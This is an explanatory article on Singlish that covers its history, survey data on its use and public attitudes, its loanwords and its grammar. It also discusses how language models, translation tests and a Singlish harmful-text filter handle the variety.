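# Singlish and how well language models understand it

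## What Singlish is

A Singaporean might send "I makan already lah, you all go first" to friends who are waiting to order dinner. In standard English, it means "I've already eaten, so go ahead without me." *Makan* is Malay for "eat", *already* shows that the eating is over, and *lah* is a particle that makes the reply sound friendly but settled. The other words are English, though a reader in London might think "go first" means going through a door first.

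Singlish, which linguists call Colloquial Singapore English, is the informal variety of English that Singaporeans use among themselves. It is a contact language, meaning a variety that arose among speakers of different languages living together. Its base and most of its vocabulary are English. Its loanwords come mainly from Malay and from Hokkien, a Chinese language of Fujian province, with fewer from other Chinese languages and Tamil. Speakers regularly leave out words that standard English requires, such as forms of "be". Singlish has no official status and no fixed spelling, so the same particle may be written *lah* or *la*. Newspapers and linguists both began to print the name "Singlish" in 1975.

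### How English met Malay and Chinese

Singapore's constitution names Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English as the country's official languages. Before independence, few residents grew up speaking English, and most Chinese families spoke a language other than Mandarin. *Language Identity & Management in Singapore* (Mathews, Tay and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Institute of Policy Studies, reports that the 1957 census recorded 33 languages, 13 of them among the Chinese population, and put English speakers at 1.8 per cent. That figure probably counts only people whose first language was English, because by 1955 more pupils attended English-medium schools than Chinese-medium ones.

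Singlish took shape in those schools. The British set up a trading post on the island in 1819, and English schooling began there by the 1830s. Many of the early pupils spoke Baba Malay, a mixture of Malay and Hokkien that long-settled Chinese families used at home, or Kristang, a Portuguese creole. By 1921 Chinese pupils had become the largest group, and they brought Hokkien, Teochew and Cantonese with them. Outside lessons, the children often spoke a simple Malay close to Bazaar Malay, the trading language of the markets. The first teachers came from Europe, India and Ceylon. Local teachers later replaced them, and Rebecca Starr, a linguist at the National University of Singapore, attributes much of the Malay and southern Chinese influence on Singlish to this change. Girls then gained access to English schools, and from about the 1930s some children learned English at home.

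After independence in 1965, the government made English the working language. According to Mathews and colleagues, it did so because no ethnic group could claim English as its own and because trade depended on it. By the 1970s English was the main language of instruction. Military service also helped spread Singlish by putting young men from every ethnic group in the same barracks.

English has since become the main home language. The newest figures come from the *General Household Survey 2025* (2026), a mid-decade survey that Singapore's Department of Statistics (SingStat) runs between censuses. The table compares them with results from the 2010 and 2020 censuses. All figures are percentages of residents aged five and over.

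| Language most often spoken at home | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.3 | 48.3 | 58.1 |
| Mandarin | 35.6 | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| Other Chinese languages | 14.3 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Malay | 12.2 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Tamil | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

SingStat figures show that the share of residents who mainly speak English at home rose between 2020 and 2025 from 47.6 to 57.1 per cent among Chinese, from 39.0 to 53.2 among Malays and from 59.2 to 65.4 among Indians. Of those who mainly speak English at home, 80.5 per cent also speak a vernacular language there. The published categories don't include Singlish. A family that speaks Singlish presumably counts as English-speaking, so the figures combine growth in Singlish and standard English without showing how much each contributed.

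### Where Singlish stops

Standard Singapore English is the formal English of schools, government and the press, and its grammar is close to that of British English. Most sentences are clearly either Standard English or Singlish, but "May I ask where is the toilet?" is harder to classify. A British speaker would say "where the toilet is", yet the person asking is plainly being polite and formal. The linguist Anthea Fraser Gupta, whose work from about 1990 separated the two varieties, listed the features of each. Singlish has particles, verbs without subjects, conditions without "if" and sentences without "be". Standard English has questions that put the auxiliary verb before the subject, endings on nouns and verbs, and verb groups with modals such as "may". By her list, the toilet question is standard, because "May I" has a modal placed before the subject and the sentence has no Singlish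 features.

A Singapore accent is separate from Singlish. A newsreader may pronounce *kettle* and *cattle* alike, as many Singaporeans do, while reading a script in standard English. But the two can be hard to distinguish in a sentence like "I passed the exam yesterday". Many Singaporeans drop the last consonant of a cluster, which turns "passed" into "pass". Someone transcribing the recording then has to guess whether the speaker used standard English in a local accent or a Singlish verb with no past ending.

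Code-mixing means using material from two or more languages within one sentence, and many Singaporeans do it with languages they speak fluently. It is hard to say when a foreign word has become a Singlish word. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter for harmful Singlish text built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and quotes a forum comment about people at a late supper. Some of them have come from "chionging", and others are "lao uncles" who have been drinking for hours "liao". *Chionging* comes from a Chinese word for rushing and has an English ending, so it is clearly a Singlish word. *Liao*, "already", is an established Singlish particle. *Lao*, "old", is harder to classify because it has the same form and meaning as in Mandarin, so a reader could equally call it a loanword or a brief switch into Mandarin. One practical test is whether people who don't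 know the source language use the word. *Kiasu* (afraid of losing out) easily passes, because Malay and Indian Singaporeans say it without knowing any Hokkien.

Malaysians have a similar informal English called Manglish, which grew out of much the same mixture of languages. "Can lah, we makan there tomorrow" would sound normal in both Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, and its grammar does not show which place it came from. A mention of an HDB flat, the Singapore term for public housing, would identify it as Singlish. Researchers do not always separate the two. Foo and Khoo mention SingBERT, a language model that Zane Lim adapted with a mixture of Singlish and Manglish text.

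English speakers everywhere use texting shorthand such as "c u tmr" for "see you tomorrow". The message "u free tmr anot" also uses shorthand, but it is still Singlish when spelled out as "you free tomorrow or not", because it lacks "are" and ends in the Singlish "or not". Without other messages around it, "not free tonight" could be either Singlish or ordinary texting, because English speakers anywhere drop "I'm" when they type in a hurry, and Singlish speakers also drop it in speech.

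### The other Singlish, in Sri Lanka

In Sri Lanka, "Singlish" means Sinhala, the country's majority language, written in Latin letters, and is unrelated to Singapore. *Neural Machine Translation Approach for Singlish to English Translation* (Sandaruwan, Sumathipala and Fernando, 2021) gives the example "mama gedara yanawa", which means "I go home". The usage is ordinary there, and *Swa Bhasha* (Athukorala and Sumanathilaka, 2022) uses the name in the same sense in a study of converting messages written this way into Sinhala script.

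Sinhala written in Latin letters is also called Singlish, and the shared name has already caused a mix-up. In a list of earlier research on Singapore's Singlish, Foo and Khoo cite the paper by Sandaruwan and colleagues as the work on machine translation. The mistake doesn't affect their own filter, which they trained on comments from Singapore forums, but the same confusion could mislead someone comparing translation scores. Sandaruwan and colleagues reported 24.13 on BLEU, a score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference version, and their title matches what someone looking for research on Singapore would type into a search engine. They made most of their sentence pairs by translating English sentences into Sinhala with Google's software and converting the pronunciation guide into plain letters. Checking one example sentence before using a "Singlish to English"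 result would show which language it covers.

### Creole, scale or two varieties

A creole is a contact language that became a community's native tongue. In the textbook case, it grows out of a pidgin, a simplified language that nobody speaks natively. Foo and Khoo call Singlish an English creole, and so do many newspapers. Linguists have argued about the label since the 1970s.

John Platt, who brought the word "Singlish" into academic writing in 1975, called it a "creoloid" because it had a creole-like structure and was used both between ethnic groups and as a native language, but he found no pidgin from which it had developed. Bao Zhiming rejects the creole label on similar grounds, and adds that English reached Singapore through schools. Umberto Ansaldo thinks the label matters for history and politics but not for linguistic description. His view is persuasive when it comes to reading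 a message, since *lah* works the same way whatever its ancestry. The label is little help in explaining how a person moves between Singlish and standard English. If Singlish were a separate creole language, a speaker who switched to standard English would be changing languages, as any bilingual does, but writers who call it a creole rarely make that claim.

Platt placed all English in Singapore on one scale, with near-British English at the top, Singlish at the bottom and forms such as "He always go to the shopping centre" in between. He held that speakers' schooling and class determined how much of the scale they could use. His model therefore predicts that a lawyer can move gradually down the scale when talking to a taxi driver, while someone who left school early cannot move far up it.

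Gupta described two varieties used for different purposes, an arrangement linguists call diglossia. Singaporeans who command both choose between them according to the situation. If her account is right, particles, missing "be" and subjectless verbs should appear all at once when friends sit down to eat, and disappear all at once when a meeting starts. Education should matter much less than the occasion.

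Natasha Ann Lum, a software engineer whom Lim (2026) interviewed for the South China Morning Post article *Can lah*, fits this description closely. She orders in Singlish at the hawker centre (an open-air food court) because it creates an instant bond, and uses standard English in meetings because it gets the point across. But Platt would also expect an educated speaker to have a wide range, so her case fits both accounts. Jakob Leimgruber's counts are better evidence. He found statistical differences in how speakers use particles and "there is" sentences, and took them to support two distinct varieties. He also conceded that Singapore does not match the original definition of diglossia, in which everyone speaks the informal variety natively and each variety is used only on its own occasions. Lubna Alsagoff thinks two categories are too few. She treats Singlish and standard English as points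 of reference, with speakers moving in the space between them.

Gupta's side has the stronger argument about class, and recent opinion data support it. Among degree holders, 75.7 per cent told Mathews and colleagues that Singlish is often or always appropriate with friends, compared with 63.6 per cent of people with secondary schooling or less. Age explains part of that gap, since older Singaporeans had less schooling, and the survey measured opinions about Singlish rather than how people speak. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the old idea that people speak Singlish because they lack education. Alsagoff's objection also stands, and it matters for testing models. If speakers mix freely, a collection of real Singlish messages will include many that are only slightly Singlish, and a model may do well on those without knowing much about Singapore.

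### Official disapproval and public opinion

For decades the government treated Singlish as a problem. From August 1993 the authorities kept Singlish commercials off radio and television. In 1999 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, called it a handicap, and Goh Chok Tong, then prime minister, described it as "a broken, ungrammatical English". Goh also complained that Phua Chu Kang, the hero of a popular television comedy, made it harder to teach proper English. The scriptwriters sent the character to English classes. In 2000 the government launched the Speak Good English Movement, a yearly campaign that used festivals and free telephone lessons to encourage standard English and discourage Singlish.

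The official position has since softened. By 2016 the campaign's organisers were asking people to learn standard English alongside Singlish and to know the difference between them. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government brought Phua Chu Kang back to persuade people to get vaccinated.

The best evidence on public opinion is the working paper by Mathews and colleagues, which the institute published on 25 May 2026. They surveyed 4,000 residents between April and August 2024, including a booster sample of about 1,000 Malays and Indians, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, race and sex. People with little schooling remained somewhat under-represented. Respondents rated their own ability, with "well" defined as being able to talk about family and friends. In total, 57.8 per cent said they spoke Singlish well or very well, up from 46.8 per cent in 2013. The share who used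 it often with friends rose from 39.2 to 55.0 per cent over the same period. Answers differed sharply by age, as these percentages show.

| | Aged 18–35 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Speak Singlish well or very well | 80.0 | 29.1 |
| Use it often, very often or always with friends | 76.6 | 24.9 |
| Find it often or always appropriate with friends | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Find it often or always appropriate at a government counter | 25.2 | 17.8 |
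| Find it often or always appropriate for teachers in lessons | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| Agree or strongly agree that the government should do more to curb it | 21.2 | 38.8 |

Even among young people, only a minority think Singlish is often appropriate in lessons or at government counters. But far fewer of them object to it than older people do. Among the young, 39.9 per cent said it was rarely or never appropriate for teachers to use in lessons, compared with 72.0 per cent of people over 65. About six in ten respondents said that officials should rarely or never use it in speeches.

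Mathews and colleagues report that 47.6 per cent of residents identify most with "English or Singlish", up from 33.8 per cent in 2013. Singlish alone accounts for 8.3 points, compared with 8.4 in 2018, so all of the growth since then came from English. In The Star's *Use Singlish at work?* (2026), Mathews explains the increased identification with Singlish as an attempt to describe a national identity. Answers to a different question support this better. The share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that Singlish helps to give Singaporeans an identity rose from half in 2018 to 57.8 per cent in 2024. Indian respondents were less likely to agree, at 49.8 per cent, perhaps because Singlish contains far less Tamil than Malay or Chinese.

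Mathews and colleagues call support for more government action against Singlish "limited", at 26.8 per cent, but that figure excludes people who chose "somewhat agree". With them included, about half of residents want the government to do more. The same count for the identity question shows nearly nine in ten agreeing. Many Singaporeans are evidently fond of Singlish but also want the state to teach people not to overuse it.

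### Terms for testing language models

Mathews and colleagues also worry that AI tools that work well in standard English but badly in Singlish could reinforce Singapore's existing language hierarchies. Explaining how to check a tool for this problem requires four terms.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots are language models with extra training in following instructions, and the same chatbot can answer a question, summarise a letter or translate a message. What it does well depends heavily on its training text.

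A test set is a fixed collection of questions or sentences on which researchers compare models. They have to keep it out of the training text, or a model can score well by memorizing it. Foo and Khoo set aside 15 per cent of their 138,000 forum comments for testing. They kept comments from the same thread together, so that their filter was never tested on part of a discussion it had been trained on.

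Researchers score a model's translation by comparing it with a human one, called the reference translation. For the message about dinner, the reference might be "I've already eaten, so go ahead without me." A model that wrote "I've had my meal, you can start" would have understood the message just as well, but it would score low on a metric that counts matching words because it shares few with the reference.

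Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as Singlish forum posts. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, so it is usually the first idea for a language variety that the original training text barely covered. It does not always work. Foo and Khoo fine-tuned several models on 500,000 Singapore forum comments before building their filter, and it made almost no difference to the result.

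## Vocabulary: borrowed words and English words with new meanings

*What talking you?* (Ng and Chan, 2024) studies how models translate Singlish, using a collection of text messages that includes "haha bo pian other slot kana book very fast le lol". The sender had to accept a time slot because people had quickly booked the others. *Bo pian* is Hokkien for "no choice", *kana* is the Malay *kena*, which usually signals that something unwelcome has happened, and *le* is a particle from Mandarin. A reader who doesn't know Singlish could work out most of the message by looking up those words.

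*Developing a concept-level knowledge base for sentiment analysis in Singlish* (2017), a study of how software can recognise opinions in Singlish, divides the vocabulary into three classes: words from Singapore's other languages, English words that mean the same there as elsewhere, and English words with a different local meaning. "Blur" in "He very blur" belongs to the third class and means "confused". Because of words like this, an outsider usually recognises more of the words in a message than they understand.

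### Malay words

In *Malay Lexical Borrowings in Singapore Colloquial English*, Buang, Abdul Halim and Ramakresinin collected 64 Malay words and phrases from conversation, blogs and earlier studies, and compared how people use them in Singlish and in Malay. They are native speakers of both. For many words they found no record of older Malay meanings and relied on their own knowledge, so their account of how the words developed is less certain than their account of present-day Singlish.

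Singlish borrowed *makan* from Malay with its full range of meanings. In both languages, it can mean "eat", "food", "siphon off money" or "take advantage of someone". Buang and colleagues quote a newcomer who expects to "kena makaned by lao jiaos" on the first day at work, meaning to be bullied by the old hands. The phrase combines two Malay verbs, an English ending and a Chinese term for veterans.

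Other borrowed words kept only the senses in which someone suffers. In Singlish, *kena* means to be hit by something, *tahan* to endure it, and *kacau* to pester someone. In Malay, *kena* can also mean to suit or match, *tahan* to stop or detain, and *kacau* to mix. Whatever follows *kena* in Singlish is therefore probably bad. The online Singlish dictionary singlishdict.app illustrates the word with a parking ticket and with COVID. A reader who doesn't know that to "arrow" someone is to give them an unwanted chore can still guess that "kena arrow" describes something unpleasant.

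The Malay *belanja* means spending money, but Singlish speakers extended *blanja* to cover paying for somebody else, so "my turn to blanja you today" means "it's my turn to treat you today". Buang and colleagues observe that Singaporeans now use the word this way in Malay too. Some borrowings have largely dropped out of Singlish, such as *tarik harga* (literally "pull the price", meaning to play hard to get), which older Singaporeans who learned Malay at school may know.

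### Why there is so much Hokkien and so little Tamil

Leimgruber explains in *Singapore English* that Hokkien speakers were the largest Chinese group in nineteenth-century Singapore and dominated its commerce. Chinese residents with different home languages spoke Hokkien to one another, and Mandarin took over that role only recently. In 1980, a year after the government began its campaign to promote Mandarin, 59.5 per cent of residents mainly spoke a Chinese language other than Mandarin at home, and only 10.2 per cent spoke Mandarin.

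Besides *kiasu*, Hokkien gave Singlish many other words for moods and social failings, among them *paiseh* (embarrassed, or simply "sorry"), *kaypoh* (a busybody, or nosy) and *sian* (bored, fed up). Hokkien and Teochew speakers can understand each other, and some word lists credit both languages with *bo pian*. Cantonese contributed fewer words. One is *tapau*, to take food away, which the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) added in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Oxford Dictionary welcomes nasi lemak, alamak, 10 other M'sian words* (2025). Another is *siew dai*, used to ask a coffee stall for less sugar. Mandarin words entered Singlish late. *Singlish Message Paraphrasing* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2022), which paired Singlish messages with standard English versions, gives *mei mei*, "sister", as an example.

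The small share of Tamil words is harder to explain by population size alone. Indians were Singapore's second-largest group in the 1860s, ahead of the Malays. Singlish also has many Malay words, though Malay was the main home language of only 13.9 per cent of residents in 1980. Whether people used a language with outsiders probably mattered more. Malay was the language of the markets, and Hokkien served the Chinese majority. Tamil had neither role, and it wasn't common to all Indians, who also spoke Telugu, Malayalam, Punjabi and Bengali.

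The best-known candidate for a Tamil loanword, *goondu* (a fool), may not be Tamil. Buang and colleagues derive it from a Tamil word for someone fat and clumsy, but the Remember Singapore blog post *Best of Singlish Words and Phrases* (2011) gives the Malay *gundu* (a marble) as another possible source.

Many loanwords have taken on a figurative sense, which can mislead even a reader who knows the source language. The Malay examples below come from Buang and colleagues. The Hokkien ones follow the OED's explanations, as given in Newswav's *Oxford English Dictionary adds Malaysian and Singaporean terms in latest global update* and Free Malaysia Today's *Oxford Dictionary welcomes 'teh tarik' and 'lepak'* (2016).

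| Word | Source | Literal meaning | Meaning in Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| *atas* | Malay | up, on top | posh, snobbish |
| *lobang* | Malay | hole, gap | a useful connection |
| *kaki* | Malay | foot, leg | a friend or regular companion |
| *buaya* | Malay | crocodile | a womaniser |
| *kayu* | Malay | wood | useless, usually of a referee |
| *jialat* | Hokkien | eat + strength | in a bad way, difficult |
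| *ang moh* | Hokkien | red hair | a light-skinned person, especially a European |

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Readers can tell that they don't know a borrowed word like *jialat*, but they will probably think they understand "I send you home". In Singlish it is an offer to take someone home, often by car, but a Londoner might hear a dismissal. "Tomorrow I take off" means that the speaker has a day's leave, not that they are leaving. *On* and *off* also work as verbs, as in "on the fan" and "off the light", and a person who is "very on" is keen. theAsianparent's *More Singlish terms added into The Oxford's English Dictionary!* (2016) reports that the OED has an entry for *blur* with the sense "slow in understanding". To "act blur" is to pretend not to know.

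Some of these meanings come from Chinese. The Mandarin verb *sòng* means both to send a parcel and to see a person home, and Singlish "send" has both meanings. Chinese also has a single verb for borrowing and lending, so "Can you borrow me your calculator?" in Singlish means "Can you lend me your calculator?"

*Terror* is especially easy to misread because it has two opposite meanings. The Star's *From 'alamak' to 'nasi lemak'* (2025) reports that the OED dates the Malaysian and Singaporean sense "terrible, awful" to 1977 and the sense "admirable, excellent" to 1997. "The new boss damn terror" could therefore be a warning or a compliment. Approving uses tend to have *wah* before the word and *lah* after it, as in the dictionary's example from social media, "Wah! So terror lah".

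English words with new meanings can make a message harder to understand, but a count of foreign words misses them. Ng and Chan asked native speakers to mark every phrase from a language other than English, which is a sensible way to measure code-mixing. By that measure, "He very blur" is entirely English. Ng and Chan acknowledge the general problem. Their title, *What talking you?*, uses only English words but would still puzzle many English speakers.

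### Endings, spellings and uncertain origins

Singlish speakers often leave verbs without endings, but they can add English endings to borrowed words. Buang and colleagues found *makaning* and *makaned*, along with *agaration* (an estimate), which combines the Malay *agak-agak* (to guess) with the ending of an English noun. English words can take these endings too, as in a message in Ng and Chan's collection that uses "solo-ed" to mean "played part of a game alone".

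Buang and colleagues suggest that *makan* takes endings so readily because of its final sound. Other popular Malay verbs, such as *ponteng* (to skip school) and *bedek* (to bluff), end in *ng* or *k*, and the habit that turns "passed" into "pass" makes it harder to add an ending to them. This is plausible for *-ed* but can't be right for *-ing*, which follows *k* in *lepaking* (loafing about) and *ng* in *chionging* (rushing). Language Log's *New Singaporean and Hong Kong terms in the OED* lists *lepaking* among the 19 Singapore terms that the dictionary added in 2016.

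Variable spelling is a more practical difficulty. singlishdict.app lists *kenna*, *kana* and *kanna* as variants of *kena*, and recommends but does not require the Malay spelling. *Bo pian* also appears as *bo bian* and, in Liu and colleagues' collection, as *boh bian*. Software that searches for exact strings would treat these as unrelated words. Abbreviations add to the problem. Ng and Chan found *ps* used for *paiseh* ("sorry"), so a reader who takes *ps* to mean "postscript" will miss the apology in "ps I late".

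Loose spelling can also make two different expressions look alike. The vulgar *kena sai*, literally "hit by excrement", means getting into trouble. The Hokkien phrase *ka na sai* describes something as awful. According to singlishdict.app, Singaporeans who don't speak Hokkien often write *kena sai* when they mean *ka na sai*, because they already know the word *kena*. When someone spells *kena* as *kana*, readers can tell the two apart only by context.

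The source language of some Singlish words is uncertain. Free Malaysia Today's 2016 report quotes Jonathan Dent, an OED editor, on *wah*, an expression of surprise or admiration that may have roots in Urdu, Persian, Cantonese, Mandarin and Malay. Ng and Chan list it as Chinese. Even when a word is agreed to be Chinese, it can be unclear which Chinese language it came from. Foo and Khoo derive *chionging* from the romanised Chinese *chong*, but the spelling *chiong* is closer to the Hokkien pronunciation than to the Mandarin one. This uncertainty matters in a test that asks a model to name the source language, where a defensible answer could lose marks, but it doesn't affect a person reading the message.

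The English origin of a Singlish term can also be hard to recognize. *Go stun* means to reverse a vehicle, as in "go stun a bit" (back up a little), and Remember Singapore traces it to the nautical phrase "go astern".

### What a short definition leaves out

Liu and colleagues list *makan* among loanwords that have a one-word English equivalent, which they give as "food". Elsewhere in the paper, they translate "makan where?" as "where should we eat?" This translation is correct, but replacing *makan* with "food" would not produce it.

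More often the definition is correct but incomplete. *Ponteng* means playing truant, but Buang and colleagues point out that in Singapore "playing truant" suggests a pupil who set out for school and loitered somewhere else. Someone who *pontengs* may just have stayed at home, and the word is less accusatory.

*Bojio* is Hokkien for "didn't invite", and a person who types "bojio!" under a photo of a friend's dinner is pretending to accuse the friend of not inviting them. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which introduces a test set for the safety of language models in Singapore, describes it in a glossary as a lighthearted word for feeling left out of a gathering. That is accurate about the feeling but omits the mock accusation. Translating the word as "I feel left out" would make the joke sound like a real complaint.

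Understanding *BTO* requires knowledge about Singapore. It stands for Build-to-Order, a public housing scheme in which buyers apply for flats before construction. The OED added the noun and the verb in March 2026, and Newswav reports that the dictionary's editors describe an application as a milestone that signals long-term commitment in a relationship. So when one partner asks the other "BTO or not?", the question can amount to a marriage proposal. Translating it as "Shall we apply for a flat?" is accurate but leaves out the proposal.

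### A dictionary drafted by ChatGPT

Dictionaries are slow to make, and Singlish has many words that no publisher has recorded. For *SingDict*, described in the 2024 workshop paper *This Word Mean What*, Chow, Shin and Bond used scripts to collect Singlish words from websites, then had ChatGPT draft an entry for each. Human checkers reviewed the entries before they were exported. Anyone may reuse the dictionary under an open licence.

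The design is a limited test of how well ChatGPT understands Singlish, because people had already identified the words as Singlish and put them online. ChatGPT had only to define them, and it may have seen some of the same websites in training. A language model that can define *kaypoh* on request may still misunderstand it in a hurried message, or take *blur* for ordinary English. Still, it makes sense to have a person correct a draft instead of starting from nothing. The repository keeps ChatGPT's raw entries apart from the checked ones, so other researchers could compare them and count the corrections. That count would describe a model from 2024 or earlier, so it would be a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

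Chow and colleagues' repository has seen little activity since, and more recent work on Singlish vocabulary has taken other approaches. singlishdict.app gives each word's origin, spelling variants and dated examples from newspapers and books, which makes its definitions easier to check than ChatGPT's. The OED's March 2026 update added 14 entries from Malaysian and Singaporean English, according to the list in Malay Mail (2026). They include *jialat*, *kaypoh*, *wayang* (a Malay word for theatre, used to describe people putting on a show) and *play play* (to treat something as a joke), which Singaporeans know from Phua Chu Kang's catchphrase "Don't play play".

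*The Small World of Singlish Words*, a National University of Singapore project led by the psychologist Cynthia Siew, is the project best suited to capturing what short definitions miss. Her team is building an open database of what Singapore English words mean to people, how people feel about them and which other words they bring to mind. The word associations for *BTO* could well include "marriage".

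## Grammar: what a Singlish sentence leaves out and what it marks

Ng and Chan loosely translate *What talking you?*, the title of their study, as "what are you talking about" and add that it usually conveys frustration or disdain. The phrase is difficult because its grammar omits "are" and "about" and puts the remaining words in an order that standard English doesn't allow.

Singlish has its own grammar, although Goh Chok Tong was right that it is ungrammatical by the rules of standard English. Its speakers reject some sentences, which would make no sense if Singlish were just English with mistakes. For *Modelling Variation in Singapore English* (2009), Leimgruber recorded 36 students with an average age of 17.5. When one of them says she doesn't want to go to Changi, in the east of the island, a friend agrees with "There got ghost ah", meaning that the place has ghosts. "Got ghost" would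 also be good Singlish. "There is got ghost" would not, because *got* already takes the place of "is".

Many Singlish constructions closely match sentences in Chinese languages or Malay. The table shows some of them beside their parallels, with a word-for-word gloss of each parallel. Capitals stand for Chinese markers that have no one-word translation.

| Singlish | Meaning | Parallel, word for word |
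|---|---|---|
| This book last year I read | I read this book last year | Mandarin *Zhè běn shū wǒ qùnián dú-guo*: this volume book I last-year read-GUO |
| I go down eat | I'm going down to eat, or I went down to eat | Mandarin *Wǒ xiàqù chī*: I go-down eat |
| I don't like him already | I don't like him any more | Hokkien *Gua bo suka i liao*: I not like him LIAO |
| Here got many people | There are many people here | Hokkien *Tsitdao wu tsin tsuei laŋ*: here got very many people |
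| You got play mahjong or not? | Do (or did) you play mahjong? | Hokkien *Lu wu paʔ madzoŋ bo?*: you got play mahjong not |
| This child kena beat | This child got a beating | Bazaar Malay *Ini budak kena pukul*: this child suffer beat |
| He so clever one | He really is clever | Mandarin *Tā hěn cōngming de*: he very clever DE |
| We go walk-walk | Let's go for a stroll | Mandarin *Wǒmen qù zǒu-zou*: we go walk-walk |

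### What the reader has to supply

One message in Ng and Chan's collection sets out the plan for the first day of school and ends with the complaint "surely bring us tour around the school one" (abbreviations spelled out). It means "I'm sure they'll take us on a tour of the school", where "they" are presumably the school's staff, but the Singlish leaves out the subject. In standard English a sentence without a subject is usually a command, so an outsider will probably think the sender wants the recipient to give a tour. Several of the small models that Ng and Chan tested made the recipient or the sender the guide. The word "us" is a clue that the guide is neither of them, because it covers both.

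The final *one* is another clue that the sentence isn't a request, because it presents the statement as a settled fact, much as *de* can at the end of a Mandarin sentence. A reader who doesn't know this use may read "the school one" as a phrase that distinguishes one tour from others.

Singlish speakers can also leave out objects. After "Christmas, we don't celebrate because we are not Christians", a speaker can add "But I like", meaning "But I like it". Leimgruber compares this to a Chinese rule that lets speakers leave out a topic once an earlier sentence has established it. The rule has limits, which Leimgruber takes from a 1995 thesis by Teo. Someone who owns a car can ask a friend "You got or not?", leaving out "a car". But if someone asks whether you bought the car yesterday, "Yes, I got" is wrong and the answer has to be "Yes, I got it".

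Ho and Platt's 1993 study, as summarised by Leimgruber, found that speakers left out "be" more often before adjectives and *-ing* verbs than before nouns and places, and more often after "we", "you" and "they" than after "I", "he" or "she". These are tendencies, and "I still sleeping" is also normal Singlish. Mandarin and Malay don't need a verb between "he" and "clever" either. Outsiders usually understand such sentences but may assume that they describe the present. "They studying" can mean "they are studying" or "they were studying", depending on the conversation.

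### Topic first

"Stories I can't remember" is a complete Singlish sentence meaning "I can't remember stories", but an English reader will probably take it for the heading of a list of forgotten stories. "That place I go already", from the Language Closet blog post *Adventures in Colloquial Singaporean English (Singlish)* (2017), is similarly easy to misread. It means "I have been to that place", but its first four words look like "that place I go to".

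Chinese and Malay both let speakers name the topic first and then comment on it. Leimgruber noticed that most Singlish speakers who do this pause or add a particle after the topic, and that their pitch often rises. These signals make the structure easy to hear, but they tend to be missing from text messages because people leave out the punctuation that would show the pause.

### Verbs without a time

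Ng and Chan use "I go down eat" to show how little a Singlish verb indicates about time. The speaker may be on the way down or may have gone and come back. An English reader is likely to think the speaker regularly goes down to eat, because "I go" usually describes a habit in standard English. Adding a time word removes the ambiguity, so "i just now go down eat" must be about the past. Mandarin uses *gāngcái*, "just now", in the same way.

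Two of the most common time phrases are easy to misread. *Last time* means "in the past" and *next time* means "in the future", as *yǐqián* and *yǐhòu* do in Mandarin. "I often come here last time" means "I used to come here often". Leimgruber points out that *next time* in "Next time, when I grow up, I want to be a teacher" does not imply growing up more than once.

Singlish speakers sometimes use the past tense. Ziegeler, in *Convergence in contact grammaticalisation in Singapore English*, reports Ho and Platt's finding that speakers used a past form for 56.2 per cent of momentary past actions, 36.9 per cent of past states and 14.7 per cent of past actions that lasted or recurred. A bare verb is therefore weak evidence that something is happening now, especially if it describes a habit. Forms can vary even within one message, as when the gamer who wrote "solo-ed" continued with "then suddenly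 one hobgoblin appear behind me".

### Already, and where it came from

In Singlish, *already* can mean only that something has happened, whereas in standard English it also suggests that this was sooner than expected. "My father pass away already" reports a death, without the surprise or impatience an outsider might hear in it. *Liao* has the same meaning, so "That place I go liao" and "That place I go already" are interchangeable.

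Bao Zhiming offers the best-known explanation of how *already* acquired this use. It concerns aspect, the part of grammar that shows whether an action is finished, under way or newly begun, whatever its date. Chinese verbs have no tense endings but have a set of aspect markers. Bao argues that Singapore's speakers carried over the whole set and used English words for the markers, but that only sentences that fit English word order survived.

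| Mandarin | With English words put in | Singlish |
|---|---|---|
| *wǒ xǐ-le shǒu* | I wash already my hand | I wash my hand already |
| *wǒ kàn-guo nèi ge rén* | I see-ever that man | I ever see that man |
| *ràng wǒ kàn-kan nèi běn shū* | Let me read-read that book | Let me read that book |

Singlish speakers reject all the sentences in the middle column. English does not allow *already* between a verb and its object, so the word moved to the end. *Ever* moved in front of the verb, where English adverbs often go. "I ever see that man" means "I have seen that man before", though an outsider might take *ever* for a misspelling of "never" and understand the opposite. Mandarin doubles a verb to mean doing something briefly or casually. English has nothing like this, so Singlish speakers didn't adopt it as a general pattern.

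Leimgruber finds Bao's account convincing and extends it to *got*. But "got ghost" is ordinary Singlish even though it has no subject, which breaks the rules of English as plainly as "read-read" does. The filter describes what happened to *already* very well, but it doesn't predict which patterns will pass through it.

*The limits of relexification* (Erlewine 2017) disputes Bao's account of where *already* comes from. Mandarin has two markers pronounced *le*, one attached to the verb and one at the end of the sentence. Bao traces *already* to both, because it can mark either a completed event or a new state. Erlewine argues that the sentence-final *le* and its relatives, Hokkien *liao* and Cantonese *laa*, are enough to explain it. On this account, adding *already* to a statement always conveys that the statement is true now and presupposes that it was false before.

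"The wall white already" means that the wall is white and wasn't before. "It rain already" has two meanings, but only because "it rain" can stand for either "it is raining" or "it has rained". In the first case, the rain has just started. In the second, it may be over.

Erlewine's rule also explains why "I don't wash hand already" means "I no longer wash my hands", though outsiders can easily take it to mean "I haven't washed my hands yet". The statement that has become true is "I don't wash my hands". Singlish speakers interviewed for a 2016 student thesis accepted only the "no longer" meaning. To deny having washed, they would say "Is not I wash hand already". Similarly, "No one go school already" means that people have stopped going to school.

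Singlish differs from its sources here. In Hokkien, *liao* can combine with one word for "not" to mean "no longer" and with another to deny that something has happened. Singlish *already* can only apply to the whole sentence, including the "not". Erlewine attributes the change to a proposed universal of word order. He thinks it applies more strictly in languages where verbs can take endings, as they sometimes do in Singlish but never in Chinese. He kept both arguments in the published chapter, *A syntactic universal in a contact language* (2023).

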